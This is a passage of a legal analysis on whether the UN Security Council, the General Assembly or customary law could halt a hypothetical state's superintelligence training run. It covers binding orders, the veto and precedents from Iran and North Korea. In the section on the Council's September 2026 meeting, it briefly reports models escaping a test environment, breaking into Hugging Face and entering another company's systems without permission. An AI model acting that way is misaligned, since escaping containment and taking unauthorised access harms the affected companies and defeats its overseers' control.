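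*The Security Council as World Legislature* (Talmon 2005) gives the fullest defence of a broad reading. Talmon expects that pandemics, large-scale piracy or some kinds of environmental damage may one day count as threats in general, but he still requires a reasonable connection between the phenomenon and the use of force. To show this connection for superintelligence, the coalition could cite Katzke and Futerman's argument that rivals would have reason to attack such a project before it finished. The danger of human extinction fits Talmon's test less well, because an AI that escaped its makers would not be one state using force against another. The Ebola finding suggests that the Council would not feel bound by that distinction.

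Norland has two good replies. Companies elsewhere have trained dozens of models on a comparable scale, and nobody called those a threat to the peace. And if the risk of war comes from coalition members threatening to bomb the data centre, the Council could just as well direct its order at them. The Council could still act against Norland, because Article 39 requires neither equal treatment nor a finding of blame, but the coalition might lose votes. Its case would be stronger if it relied on evidence of what this particular training run was likely to produce, rather than on the 10^24 ceiling.

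The Council has done little to settle the matter. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), the implications of AI for findings under Article 39 remain underdeveloped. The report is mostly about AI used in conflict, so it is less relevant to Norland's case than its title suggests.

### Orders addressed to one state

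The Council has ordered several governments to give up weapons or technology programmes. It did so to Iraq in 1991, after a military coalition had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Its orders to Iran and North Korea in 2006 are closer to Norland's case, because neither country had just lost a war. In July 2006, resolution 1696 demanded that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment, including research, within a month. The Council acted under Article 40, stating that its purpose was to make the suspension mandatory. Iran continued enrichment, and in December the Council moved to Article 41 with resolution 1737, which "decides" that Iran "shall without further delay suspend" enrichment and heavy-water work, and requires all states to withhold supplies for them. The Council did not expressly find in either resolution that Iran's programme threatened the peace, and Iran used the omission to challenge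 the resolutions' legality.

In Resolution 1718, adopted in October 2006 after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council ordered the country to abandon its nuclear weapons and suspend its ballistic missile programme. The missile order is the nearest precedent for Norland. No worldwide treaty forbids ballistic missiles, so the Council was ordering a state to stop work on a technology it had never agreed to give up.

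The Council treated India and Pakistan more mildly than Iran. Both had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Norland has stayed outside the AI treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. In resolution 1172 the Council condemned the tests, demanded that there be no more, and called upon the two governments to stop developing nuclear weapons and missiles to carry them. It did not cite Chapter VII or impose sanctions. The contrast with Iran probably owes more to politics than to law, since Article 25 applied equally to all three states. Still, Norland's lawyers would point out that the Council asked two states that had never joined the relevant treaty to end their programmes, but did not order them to.

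The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium in 2006, but Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines used for enrichment, that year to about 19,000 by 2013. It cut back sharply only after negotiating the 2015 nuclear deal, which let it keep about 5,000 running. The Council endorsed the deal, accepting limited enrichment after nine years of ordering Iran to stop. Sanctions helped persuade Iran to negotiate, but the most painful ones were American and European measures that went beyond what the Council required. When Britain, France and Germany moved to restore the UN sanctions in September 2025, Iran, Russia and China denied that the restoration had any legal effect.

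North Korea's ambassador rejected resolution 1718 on the day it passed. North Korea shut down its main reactor in 2007 under a negotiated deal for aid, then restarted the programme and carried out five more nuclear tests between 2009 and 2017. India and Pakistan stopped testing but kept building weapons.

These cases suggest that an order can restrict supplies and strengthen a later bargain, but seldom stops a determined government by itself. Sanctions had several years to take effect on Iran's programme, whereas Norland's run would be over before most sanctions had an effect.

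### Laws for every state

The coalition might prefer a rule that binds every state, since a ban on Norland alone would not apply to the next holdout. Marschik writes in *The Security Council as World Legislator* (2005) that until 2001 even the Council's most inventive measures had been tied to a conflict in a particular place. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, broke with that practice by ordering all states to criminalize the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists refuge and freeze their assets.

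Talmon compares two resolutions that ordered states to freeze assets. One, from 2002, covered Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Resolution 1373 used nearly the same words but applied them to anyone who commits or attempts a terrorist act. He reserves the word "legislation" for rules like those in 1373, which are general, apply to an indefinite number of cases and usually have no end date. By that definition, he counts four times the Council had legislated by 2005: Resolutions 1373 and 1540, and two resolutions that shielded certain peacekeepers from the International Criminal Court.

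Several provisions of resolution 1373 closely followed a treaty on terrorist financing that was not yet in force. The Council thus imposed many of the treaty's duties on states that had never ratified it. This is the best precedent for a coalition that wants to apply rules from an AI treaty to a state that refused to sign.

Resolution 1540 (2004) is closer in subject, because it deals with dangerous technology. It has three main requirements:

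- States must give no support to non-state actors trying to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means of delivering them.
- They must pass and enforce laws against such attempts.
- They must account for and guard sensitive materials, and control exports and borders.

It also set up a committee that governments report to. But it does not mention AI, require any state to give up its own weapons, or prescribe penalties, and it lets each government choose its own legal methods.

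A resolution on superintelligence modelled on resolution 1540 would not stop Norland. Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. That definition excludes a government laboratory and probably also a private company with a government licence for the training run. To stop Norland, a general resolution would have to limit what states themselves may do, which the Council avoided in 2004.

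### The dispute over Council legislation

Governments welcomed resolution 1373 at first. Thirty-seven states and the Palestinian observer spoke about it in a Council debate in January 2002, and none complained that the Council was making law. States began to object with resolution 1540. India worried that the Council was taking on new and wider powers to legislate for the whole world, and Cuba, Mexico and Namibia raised similar concerns. Egypt denied that the Council had any legislative authority. Indonesia, Iran and Algeria considered global legislation inconsistent with the Charter, though Algeria then voted for the resolution, which passed unanimously. According to Wang, the United States, Russia, France and China largely ignored the question of the Council's mandate, and the United Kingdom denied that the text was legislation at all.

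The legal objection to the practice is that Chapter VII lets the Council act only on specific situations and conflicts, as Matthew Happold argued in 2003 when writing about resolution 1373. On this view, the Council can respond to an emergency, but new general rules have to come from treaties, which states negotiate and may refuse. The examples in Article 41, such as cutting rail links or diplomatic relations, support this reading because they are all measures against a particular target. Critics also object that fifteen governments, five of them permanent members, would be writing law for 193, and that those five could veto any rule they did not want applied to themselves.

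Talmon answers most of these points. He accepts that the Council is unrepresentative, but notes that this is equally true when it authorises a war, and he finds it hard to see why a rule on bank accounts needs more democratic support than an invasion. He argues that members already gave their consent in Article 25. He also argues that the Council's powers depend on the Charter's wording, not on a general idea of the Council's role, and that the word "measures" is broad. Rosand (2004), in *The Security Council as "Global Legislator"*, adds that the Charter's text does not require the Council to act on a particular situation, and that threats such as terrorism are not confined to a single time or place. He also stresses how slow it was to rely on treaties. When the Council adopted resolution 1373, only two states had joined all twelve existing treaties on terrorism.

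Talmon also argues, less persuasively, that if the Council can order states to freeze the assets of each person behind a specific terrorist act, it must be able to order the same for all such people. But a power to decide cases does not normally include a power to make general rules. For example, a judge who can fine every speeding driver has no power to set the speed limit. Happold objects to exactly this step from cases to rules, so Talmon's argument assumes what it needs to prove.

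Talmon also sets limits, which he derives from the Charter's text, proportionality and respect for existing treaties. The Council can legislate only on peace and security, and each general duty needs a genuine link to that subject. For example, it may regulate payments connected with terrorism, but not banking as a whole. Article 26 creates a further difficulty for an AI ban. It makes the Council responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments and submitting them to members, and Talmon considers such plans non-binding. Opponents of a worldwide limit on training runs could call it arms control and argue that the Council may only propose it. That objection would be much weaker against an order to Norland alone.

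The practical record is mixed. Talmon compares the European Commission, which has roughly 24,000 permanent staff and checks whether EU members carry out EU directives, with the twenty or so experts who reviewed national reports under resolution 1373. By 2016 the committee on resolution 1540 was working with 64,076 possible national measures, or 332 for each UN member. *The Security Council as World Legislator* (Chesterman 2004) treats Council legislation as a shortcut that still depends on states to take part and comply.

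Scholars also dispute whether governments have since come to accept the practice. Musmeci (2023) finds that governments welcomed and widely sponsored later general resolutions against foreign terrorist fighters. Wang argues that the Council has largely avoided legislating over the past decade and that rivalry among the great powers now rules out any expansion of the practice. Wang rejects the idea that the Council has a legislative power, but still regards the existing resolutions as binding. A coalition that managed to obtain a general resolution could therefore expect most governments to treat it as law, even if many resented it.

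An order to a single state is the safer choice for the coalition's immediate problem. Opinio Juris' *Legislator of Last Resort* (2007) concludes that the Council's legitimacy is more secure when it enforces than when it legislates. The paper does make a case for legislating on weapons proliferation, partly because that field is carefully defined, but nobody could yet say the same of superintelligence.

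### What courts can do about an unlawful order

No court has a general power to strike down a Council decision, but a judge may have to consider whether one is valid while deciding another case, as the *Tadić* judges did.

Britain and the United States wanted Libya to hand over two Libyans for trial for the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. In March 1992 Libya asked the ICJ to protect its right to prosecute the suspects itself under the Montreal Convention, an aviation treaty. Three days after the hearings ended, the Council adopted resolution 748 under Chapter VII, requiring Libya to comply with the demand for surrender. In April the judges refused interim protection by 11 votes to 5. They held that, at first sight, Article 25 obliged Libya to obey the resolution and Article 103 put that duty above the Montreal Convention.

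The court did not decide whether the resolution was valid. It allowed the case to proceed in 1998, but the parties withdrew it in 2003 before a final judgment. Norland could therefore hope to raise the question of validity eventually, if a treaty gave the court jurisdiction, but it could not count on an injunction within 72 days.

Individuals have done better in regional courts. The Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as an associate of al-Qaeda in 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. In September 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had never shown him the evidence against him or given him a fair chance to answer it. The judges reviewed only the European regulation and left the Council's resolution untouched. EU governments therefore still had a duty under the Charter to carry out the freeze, but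 their own courts forbade them to do it in that way. The Council later appointed an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list, and Kadi came off it in 2012. If the Council froze the assets of Norland's chief engineers, they could bring similar claims in Europe, but winning would not entitle Norland to resume training.

The stronger check on the Council is political. States can challenge it through the General Assembly or refuse to comply, according to IILJ (2017), a research institute at New York University's law school. In June 1998, African governments announced they would stop observing the flight ban on Libya unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. Both accepted within three months, and Libya surrendered the suspects in April 1999, seven years after the Council's order.

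### An order to Norland

The order would open with an express finding that Norland's project threatens international peace and security, then state that the Council is acting under Chapter VII and taking measures under Article 41. Iran's objections show why the order should include the finding, and naming Article 41 makes clear that the order does not authorise force. The numbered operative paragraphs, which create the duties, might read as follows.

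1. *Decides* that Norland shall immediately suspend any training run designed to exceed 10^24 operations, counting work split between sites or stages as one run.
2. *Decides* that Norland shall seal all saved versions of the model and shall not use, copy or transfer them.
3. *Decides* that Norland shall admit inspectors named by the Council within 24 hours and give them access to the chips and operating records.
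4. *Decides* that all states shall prevent the supply to Norland of AI chips, related equipment and rented computing time for such a run.
5. *Requests* a report on compliance from the inspectors within seven days.
6. *Decides* to review these measures in the light of that report, and to end them once the inspectors confirm that the danger has passed.

The ceiling comes from the AI treaty but would bind Norland only through the Charter, so the text has to state the rule in full rather than tell Norland to obey a treaty it never joined. Developers save copies of a model during training, so without the second paragraph Norland could stop training as asked and send a nearly finished system abroad. The sixth paragraph ties the order to a particular danger, which makes it look less like permanent legislation.

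Resolution 1718 came only five days after North Korea's test, and fourteen such intervals would fit into Norland's run. Other cases took much longer.

| Starting point | Resolution | Days |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea's first test, October 2006 | 1718 | 5 |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 1373 | 17 |
| India's first test of May 1998 | 1172 | 26 |
| North Korea's fifth test, September 2016 | 2321 | 82 |
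| International Atomic Energy Agency's vote to report Iran to the Council, February 2006 | 1696 | 177 |
| US call for a resolution on weapons proliferation, September 2003 | 1540 | 218 |

Even the fastest response would come too late to keep Norland under the treaty's ceiling. After five days of training, Norland would have performed about 3.5×10^24 operations, more than three times the ceiling, though only 7 percent of the planned run. The Iranian case is the closer match, because the Council was dealing with continuing work whose purpose was in dispute, whereas a nuclear test is a sudden event that seismographs detect around the world. At the pace of resolution 1696, the coalition would have to bring its case 105 days before training began to get an order by the last day of the run.

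It could shorten the wait by asking the Council to find in advance that developing superintelligence anywhere threatens the peace, much as Council members declared in 1992 that the spread of weapons of mass destruction did. A later resolution would only have to apply that finding to Norland, but it would still need its own vote.

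## Counting the votes in the Security Council and working around the veto

Every order to Norland has to pass a vote under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter. A decision on anything except procedure needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". In practice, a permanent member vetoes a decision only by voting against it, although the phrase read literally would require all five to vote in favour. The Council has long accepted abstentions, and the ICJ endorsed the practice in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, after South Africa challenged a resolution on which Britain and the Soviet Union had abstained.

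Procedural decisions, such as putting a subject on the agenda, also need nine votes, but no member can veto them. In January 2022 Russia and China voted against holding a meeting on the Russian troops massed near Ukraine, but it went ahead with ten votes in favour. The coalition could therefore get Norland's project discussed over a permanent member's objection. It could not avoid a veto by calling an order procedural, because a permanent member can also veto the decision on whether a question is procedural.

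### Three counts for an order against Norland

Suppose no permanent member wants to protect Norland. The United States and China, which lead the coalition, vote for the order along with France and Britain, and Russia abstains. The coalition then needs five of the ten elected members to reach the required nine votes. Any seven members can defeat the order by abstaining. In December 2014, a draft setting a deadline for Israel to withdraw from occupied Palestinian territory won only eight votes, so it would have failed even if the United States had not voted against it. Half the elected members leave at the end of each year, so a 72-day run that began in December would finish under a partly new Council.

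If Russia is Norland's ally and votes against the order, it fails even if the other fourteen members vote in favour. In June 2025, the United States vetoed a draft demanding a ceasefire in Gaza that the other fourteen members supported. An ally can also agree not to veto in return for changes to the text. Russia voted for sanctions on Iran in December 2006 after the drafters exempted the reactor that a Russian company was building at Bushehr. An order to Norland might similarly pass if it exempted chips from the ally's firms.

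The coalition's position is no better if the holdout is a permanent member. Article 27(3) requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from decisions on peaceful settlement, which are mostly recommendations under Chapter VI, so the holdout could vote on a Chapter VII order addressed to itself. Even this limited duty to abstain has little force in practice. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and had eleven votes in favour. Norway objected that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained, but the veto stood.

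| Situation | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protector | 10 | 0 | 5, including Russia | Adopted |
| No protector, but two more elected members abstain | 8 | 0 | 7, including Russia | Fails |
| Russia protects Norland | 14 | 1 | 0 | Vetoed |
| A permanent member is the holdout | 14 | 1 | 0 | Vetoed |

### Whom the veto protects

The United States and China are the states most able to build superintelligence, and each can veto any Security Council resolution ordering it to stop. Britain and France, which also have leading AI companies, can do the same. Removing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members must ratify any amendment.

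The veto also protects allies of the permanent members. The United States has vetoed more than forty drafts critical of Israel, and Russia vetoed more than a dozen on Syria during its civil war. A rich state that bought its chips from American companies and hosted their data centres might expect similar help from Washington. The Council therefore has the most power over states that no permanent member would protect, and few of those could assemble 20,000 advanced chips.

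### Where the permanent members stand on AI

The Norland example assumes that Washington and Beijing lead a coalition for a ban. In 2026 neither government came close to that position.

The Council had held three formal meetings on AI by September 2025, called by Britain, the United States and South Korea. Its members agreed that misuse of the technology could threaten peace but disagreed on what the Council should do, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some wanted to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised bodies. That December, Council members Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on AI's risks and benefits, as the Stimson Center recounts in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

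The Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency that month, convened it. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, set out his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). In July, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic models had entered another company's systems without permission. Barrot argued that models able to act outside their designers' limits are a real threat, grave enough for the Council to take up. France also told the Council that AI makes it easier to obtain expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to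 the Security Council* (2026).

This helps the coalition with Article 39, since a permanent member has now linked AI itself to international security. But the meeting was a briefing, so the Council didn't vote on a finding. France doesn't want to stop frontier AI either. President Macron told the General Assembly that week that France intends to take part in the race to develop it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), published on 9 November, calls for advanced AI that is safe, useful and widely accessible.

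The United States objected to any international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He had said much the same at the 2025 debate (Klare 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

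Despite these statements, the United States might not veto an order to Norland. It has often opposed international limits on itself while backing Council orders against particular governments, including Iran and North Korea, and it might treat a rival's training run the same way. It would be much less likely to accept a ceiling of 10^24 operations in the text, because American companies routinely exceed that.

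China is more open to international rules. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that Beijing does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, its vice foreign minister called in 2025 for urgent agreement on global governance. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reported that Ambassador Fu Cong warned against "digital hegemony" at the September meeting and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity". Norland could use that language to argue that governments with advanced AI of their own were denying the technology to everyone else.

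Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said Western states were over-represented there and might impose their own approach, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. He wanted specialised UN bodies to deal with cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, and each state to decide how humans keep control of AI. He said any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Requiring consensus among all UN members would give Norland a veto too.

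Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, said governments must ensure that AI is safe and its developers transparent, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account. Among the elected members, Liberia made a stronger claim than most about the Council's authority, calling any technology that affects war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability "squarely within the purview of the Council".

The invited experts asked for measures short of a prohibition. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and agreements promoting AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs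 on loss-of-control risk* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for secure channels to share warnings. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments.

The United States and China have since reached a narrow deal on AI incidents outside UN processes, according to the Center on International Cooperation. At a Council debate on technology and conflict on 24 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also said the Council had a special duty to keep competition over technology from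 destabilising peace. States can report incidents and manage risk while still building superintelligence, so neither the deal nor the speech adds votes for a ban.

### Taking the case to the General Assembly

If a veto blocks the Council, the coalition can turn to the General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. It can do so under the *Uniting for Peace* resolution of November 1950, which the United States promoted after Soviet vetoes during the Korean War. The resolution applies when disagreement among the permanent members prevents the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression. Nine Council members, or a majority of UN members, can then call the Assembly into emergency session within 24 hours. The Council's vote to call the session is procedural, so no permanent member can veto it.

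This route is quick and would fit easily into Norland's 72 days. Russia vetoed the draft on Ukraine on 25 February 2022, and the Council called an emergency session two days later. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia ignored the demand.

The Assembly can only recommend such measures. In *Certain Expenses* (1962), an advisory opinion on who had to pay for peacekeeping, the ICJ confirmed that only the Council can order coercive action. *Uniting for Peace* lets the Assembly recommend force in response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but not a threat to the peace, and a training run would be at most a threat. Because a recommendation creates no duty under the Charter, Article 103 would not excuse a state that followed one by breaking a trade agreement with Norland.

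The closest precedent for a chip embargo dates from May 1951. After China entered the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended that every state stop sending China and North Korea arms, petroleum and goods useful for making arms. The Soviet Union went on supplying both. A similar resolution on Norland would help governments that already wanted to refuse it chips justify doing so politically, but the reseller's country could lawfully let Norland's order go ahead.

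A two-thirds majority may also be hard to reach in the General Assembly, which needs one among members voting yes or no to make recommendations on peace and security. Kommersant reported that in November 2026 an Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and sent it to the full Assembly for December. That was 58 percent of the yes and no votes, and two-thirds would have been 91. The draft excluded military uses and affirmed human rights, so it was much milder than a ban. Some governments probably opposed it because Russia sponsored it, so the result is only a rough guide to how they would vote on Norland.

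### Debates after a veto, and promises not to use it

A standing rule adopted in April 2022 requires the Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the same situation. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule. China and Russia used the first such debate, in June 2022, to defend their vetoes on North Korea. The rule makes a veto more embarrassing but does not change its legal effect. A protector willing to defend Norland in the Council would probably defend it in the Assembly too.

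In 2015, France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. A separate voluntary code of conduct from the same year asks all Council members not to vote against credible drafts to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than 100 governments support each pledge. France and Britain, which have not cast a veto since 1989, have signed the code, but China, Russia and the United States have not. Neither pledge covers dangerous technologies.

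The coalition could write a stronger promise into the AI treaty, with members that hold permanent Security Council seats agreeing never to veto an order enforcing the ban. If the United States and China joined, only the other three permanent members would remain free to veto. But if the United States or China broke the promise, its veto would still block the order, because Article 27(3) of the UN Charter makes no exception for votes that breach another treaty. The other parties could complain only that it had broken the AI treaty.

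### Acting through a regional organisation

Chapter VIII of the Charter encourages regional bodies, such as the African Union, to help keep the peace. Article 53 forbids them to take "enforcement action" without the Council's authorisation, so the veto still applies to anything that counts as enforcement.

Governments have disputed which regional measures need the Council's approval under Article 53. In 1960 the Organization of American States imposed diplomatic and economic sanctions on the Dominican Republic, whose government had backed an attempt to kill Venezuela's president. The Soviet Union asked the Council to approve the sanctions, which would have established that they needed approval. The United States replied that any state could break off trade or diplomatic relations on its own, so a group of states could too. The Council merely took note of the decision. Regional bodies have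 since imposed many sanctions without asking the Council, and most lawyers now read Article 53's approval requirement as applying largely to force.

Even there, approval has sometimes come late. West African states sent troops into Liberia's civil war in August 1990 without the Council's authorisation, and the Council commended their efforts afterwards. Relying on later approval would be a poor plan against Norland, since a protector able to veto an order could also veto the approval. A regional body could more safely coordinate sanctions that its members were already free to impose. If Norland belonged to the body and had accepted its powers in advance, the body could also rely on that consent, but no regional organisation appears to have been given power over AI training.

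### North Korea and the problem of renewal

Russia and China voted for every round of sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. In the last of these, resolution 2397, the Council stated that it would restrict oil supplies further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea launched one in March 2022. On 26 May the United States put to the vote a draft that would have cut the permitted oil supply. China and Russia vetoed it, and the other thirteen members voted in favour.

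The coalition should be wary of relying on an advance finding that superintelligence threatens the peace, because the Council lacked the votes to tighten the sanctions even after stating that it intended to do so.

The second veto ended the panel of experts that had investigated breaches of the sanctions since 2009. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and in March 2024 Russia, which the panel was investigating for buying North Korean arms, vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April. That October eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. It publishes reports, but it has no UN mandate and relies on what its members can find out.

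The sanctions survived because they have no end date, so lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. Lawyers call this a reverse veto. An order to Norland should therefore set no end date for either the restrictions or the inspectors' mandate. Norland's supporters would then need nine votes and no veto to stop either one. But this makes the first vote harder to win, since a government that would accept a six-month order may refuse one that it could not end alone.

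### The Iran snapback

In 2015 negotiators found a way to turn the reverse veto into a means of restoring sanctions that the Council had already lifted. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, ended the earlier sanctions but provided for their return. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated, so the procedure put the opposite question to the vote:

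1. A state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that Iran has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If no member proposes one within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto the resolution keeping them lifted.

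The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members objected, most arguing that the United States was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes, from Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later by the same count. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27 September. Neither draft came near the nine votes needed to pass, so Britain, France and the United States did not need their vetoes to block them.

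Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the three European governments' notice was void because those governments had broken the deal themselves and skipped its dispute procedure. On 18 October 2025, the original expiry date of resolution 2231, they joined Iran in declaring that all the resolution's restrictions had ended. Western governments regard the sanctions as binding again. Neither side can settle the question by a vote, because each could veto the other's resolution. The Council's sanctions committees also work by consensus, which lets Russia and China obstruct UN enforcement, so in practice the restored sanctions depend on the governments that accept them.

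The coalition could adapt this procedure if it obtained the Council's agreement before a holdout appeared. The Council would adopt an order against large training runs, suspend it, and let any of several named states bring it into force against a particular country by giving notice. The order would then apply unless the Council voted to keep it suspended. If the wait were 30 days, as it was for Iran, and a state gave notice on the day training began, Norland would have performed about 2×10^25 operations before it had to stop, about twenty times the treaty's ceiling. A shorter wait would reduce the excess, and giving notice when the chips were installed could bring the order into force before training started.

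The arguments over Iran suggest two further changes. The resolution should name the states that can give notice and specify whether they keep that right if they leave the AI treaty. It should also tie the notice to something measurable, such as a cluster above a stated size, and require no prior dispute procedure that an opponent could claim those states had skipped.

Any of the five permanent members could still veto such a resolution, and American policy in 2026 makes a veto likely. Russia and China accepted the Iranian version, but it covered one country for ten years and restored sanctions they had already supported. A rival could invoke a standing order on AI against their allies or against them. They would probably demand an exemption for the permanent members, which would leave the states closest to superintelligence outside the order.

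## Arguing that a ban has become customary law

Customary law forms without a vote, so a permanent member cannot veto it as it can a Security Council order. If a ban on building superintelligence had become custom, it would bind Norland without Norland's signature, a possibility that Article 38 of the Vienna Convention leaves open. Norland's run would then be a breach, and other states could respond with countermeasures. This argument fails on the record up to December 2026, and it would probably keep failing for years after a prohibition treaty came into force, even if the United States and China were members.

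### Practice and belief

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) is the usual guide to proving that a customary rule exists. A lawyer must separately prove general practice and *opinio juris*, which is states' acceptance of that practice as law. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but this isn't a customary rule because none of them thinks it has a legal duty to do so. If states believe something is law but don't generally practice it, it is only an aspiration.

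State practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent, but no fixed number of states is required and not every state has to take part. A few breaches do not destroy a rule, particularly if the offending state denies the facts or pleads an exception, because it then concedes that the rule exists.

Almost anything a state does officially can be evidence of customary law, including its laws, court decisions, diplomatic notes, votes and public statements. Companies' conduct is not state practice, but a government's reaction to it can be. So the dozens of commercial models above the draft treaty's ceiling matter mainly because governments allowed them. Secret conduct does not count until other states learn of it, so if the United States had secretly cancelled a military project to build superintelligence, that decision would not support a customary ban while it remained secret.

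A customary prohibition is hard to prove because states comply with it by doing nothing. The International Law Commission counts inaction as state practice only when it is deliberate. No state has built superintelligence, but none has been able to yet, so the fact that they haven't built it doesn't show deliberate restraint. The judges in the *Lotus* case also said in 1927 that abstention creates custom only if states are conscious of a duty to abstain.

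### The North Sea cases

A treaty may record a customary rule that states already follow, or crystallise one that is still forming while they negotiate. It may also generate a new rule, if states come to follow its terms as general law and not merely as a promise to the other members. A treaty prohibiting superintelligence would have to generate a new rule, because states have no existing practice of refusing to build it.

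The leading authority on how a treaty generates custom is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*, decided in February 1969. West Germany was dividing the bed of the North Sea with Denmark and the Netherlands. Under a 1958 convention, the boundary should run at an equal distance from both coasts unless the neighbours agreed otherwise or special circumstances applied. Germany's coast curves inwards, so equidistant lines from either end would converge in front of it and leave Germany a small share. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it, and Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the equidistance rule bound it anyway because the rule had become custom.

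The court rejected the argument by 11 votes to 6. The judges agreed that a treaty rule can become customary law and bind countries that never joined the treaty, but said this was "not lightly to be regarded as having been attained".

They first asked whether the text was "norm-creating", meaning suitable as a basis for general law. They doubted that it was, because the convention put agreement between neighbours first, left the meaning of "special circumstances" unclear and let members opt out of the rule through reservations.

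They then said that very widespread and representative participation in a treaty might be enough by itself to make its rule customary law, if it included the states whose interests were specially affected. About 40 states had joined, which they called respectable but "hardly sufficient". They refused to assume that the states that had not joined supported the rule. A government might have failed to ratify for reasons other than disapproval, but that did not prove it accepted the rule.

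Denmark and the Netherlands also cited about fifteen boundaries that followed the equidistance method. Over half the states concerned belonged to the convention or soon joined it, so they were presumably applying the treaty. The rest might have chosen the method because it was convenient. The convention had been in force for less than five years, but the judges did not think that ruled out a customary rule. They did require practice within a short period to be "both extensive and virtually uniform", and to show that states recognised a legal obligation.

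The MIRI draft would do poorly on the first of these points. "Do not build superintelligence" could serve as a general rule, but a ceiling of 10^24 operations is less suitable. The draft's Executive Council could change the ceiling, and a customary rule can hardly form around a number that two governments may revise at will.

Members' compliance would not prove much either. Richard Baxter, an American lawyer who later sat on the ICJ, pointed out in 1970 that the more states join a treaty, the harder it becomes to show what the law is outside it. If 180 of the UN's 193 members joined the AI treaty, only the other 13 could show restraint that was not attributable to the treaty. How members treat outsiders is better evidence. The coalition's case would be stronger if members sent Norland a note saying that its run is illegal, but not if they merely refused to sell it chips, since a state may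 refuse a sale for any reason.

### Whose practice carries most weight

A court looks especially at the states most involved in an activity, which are called "specially affected" states. For a rule about navigation, the International Law Commission gives coastal states and flag states as examples. It adds that the term does not mean powerful states.

A ban on superintelligence would most obviously affect the United States and China, which have the leading laboratories. Britain and France also have AI companies, while the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply machines, memory or materials for the chips. The ban could not become custom if these states ignored it, even if 150 others observed it. In the North Sea cases, the judges made allowance for landlocked countries, which had no reason to join a convention about the seabed. A country with no large chip cluster is in a similar position,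 since it gives up little by supporting a ban. Norland, with 20,000 chips, gives up a lot, so its opposition would count for more than that of most states its size.

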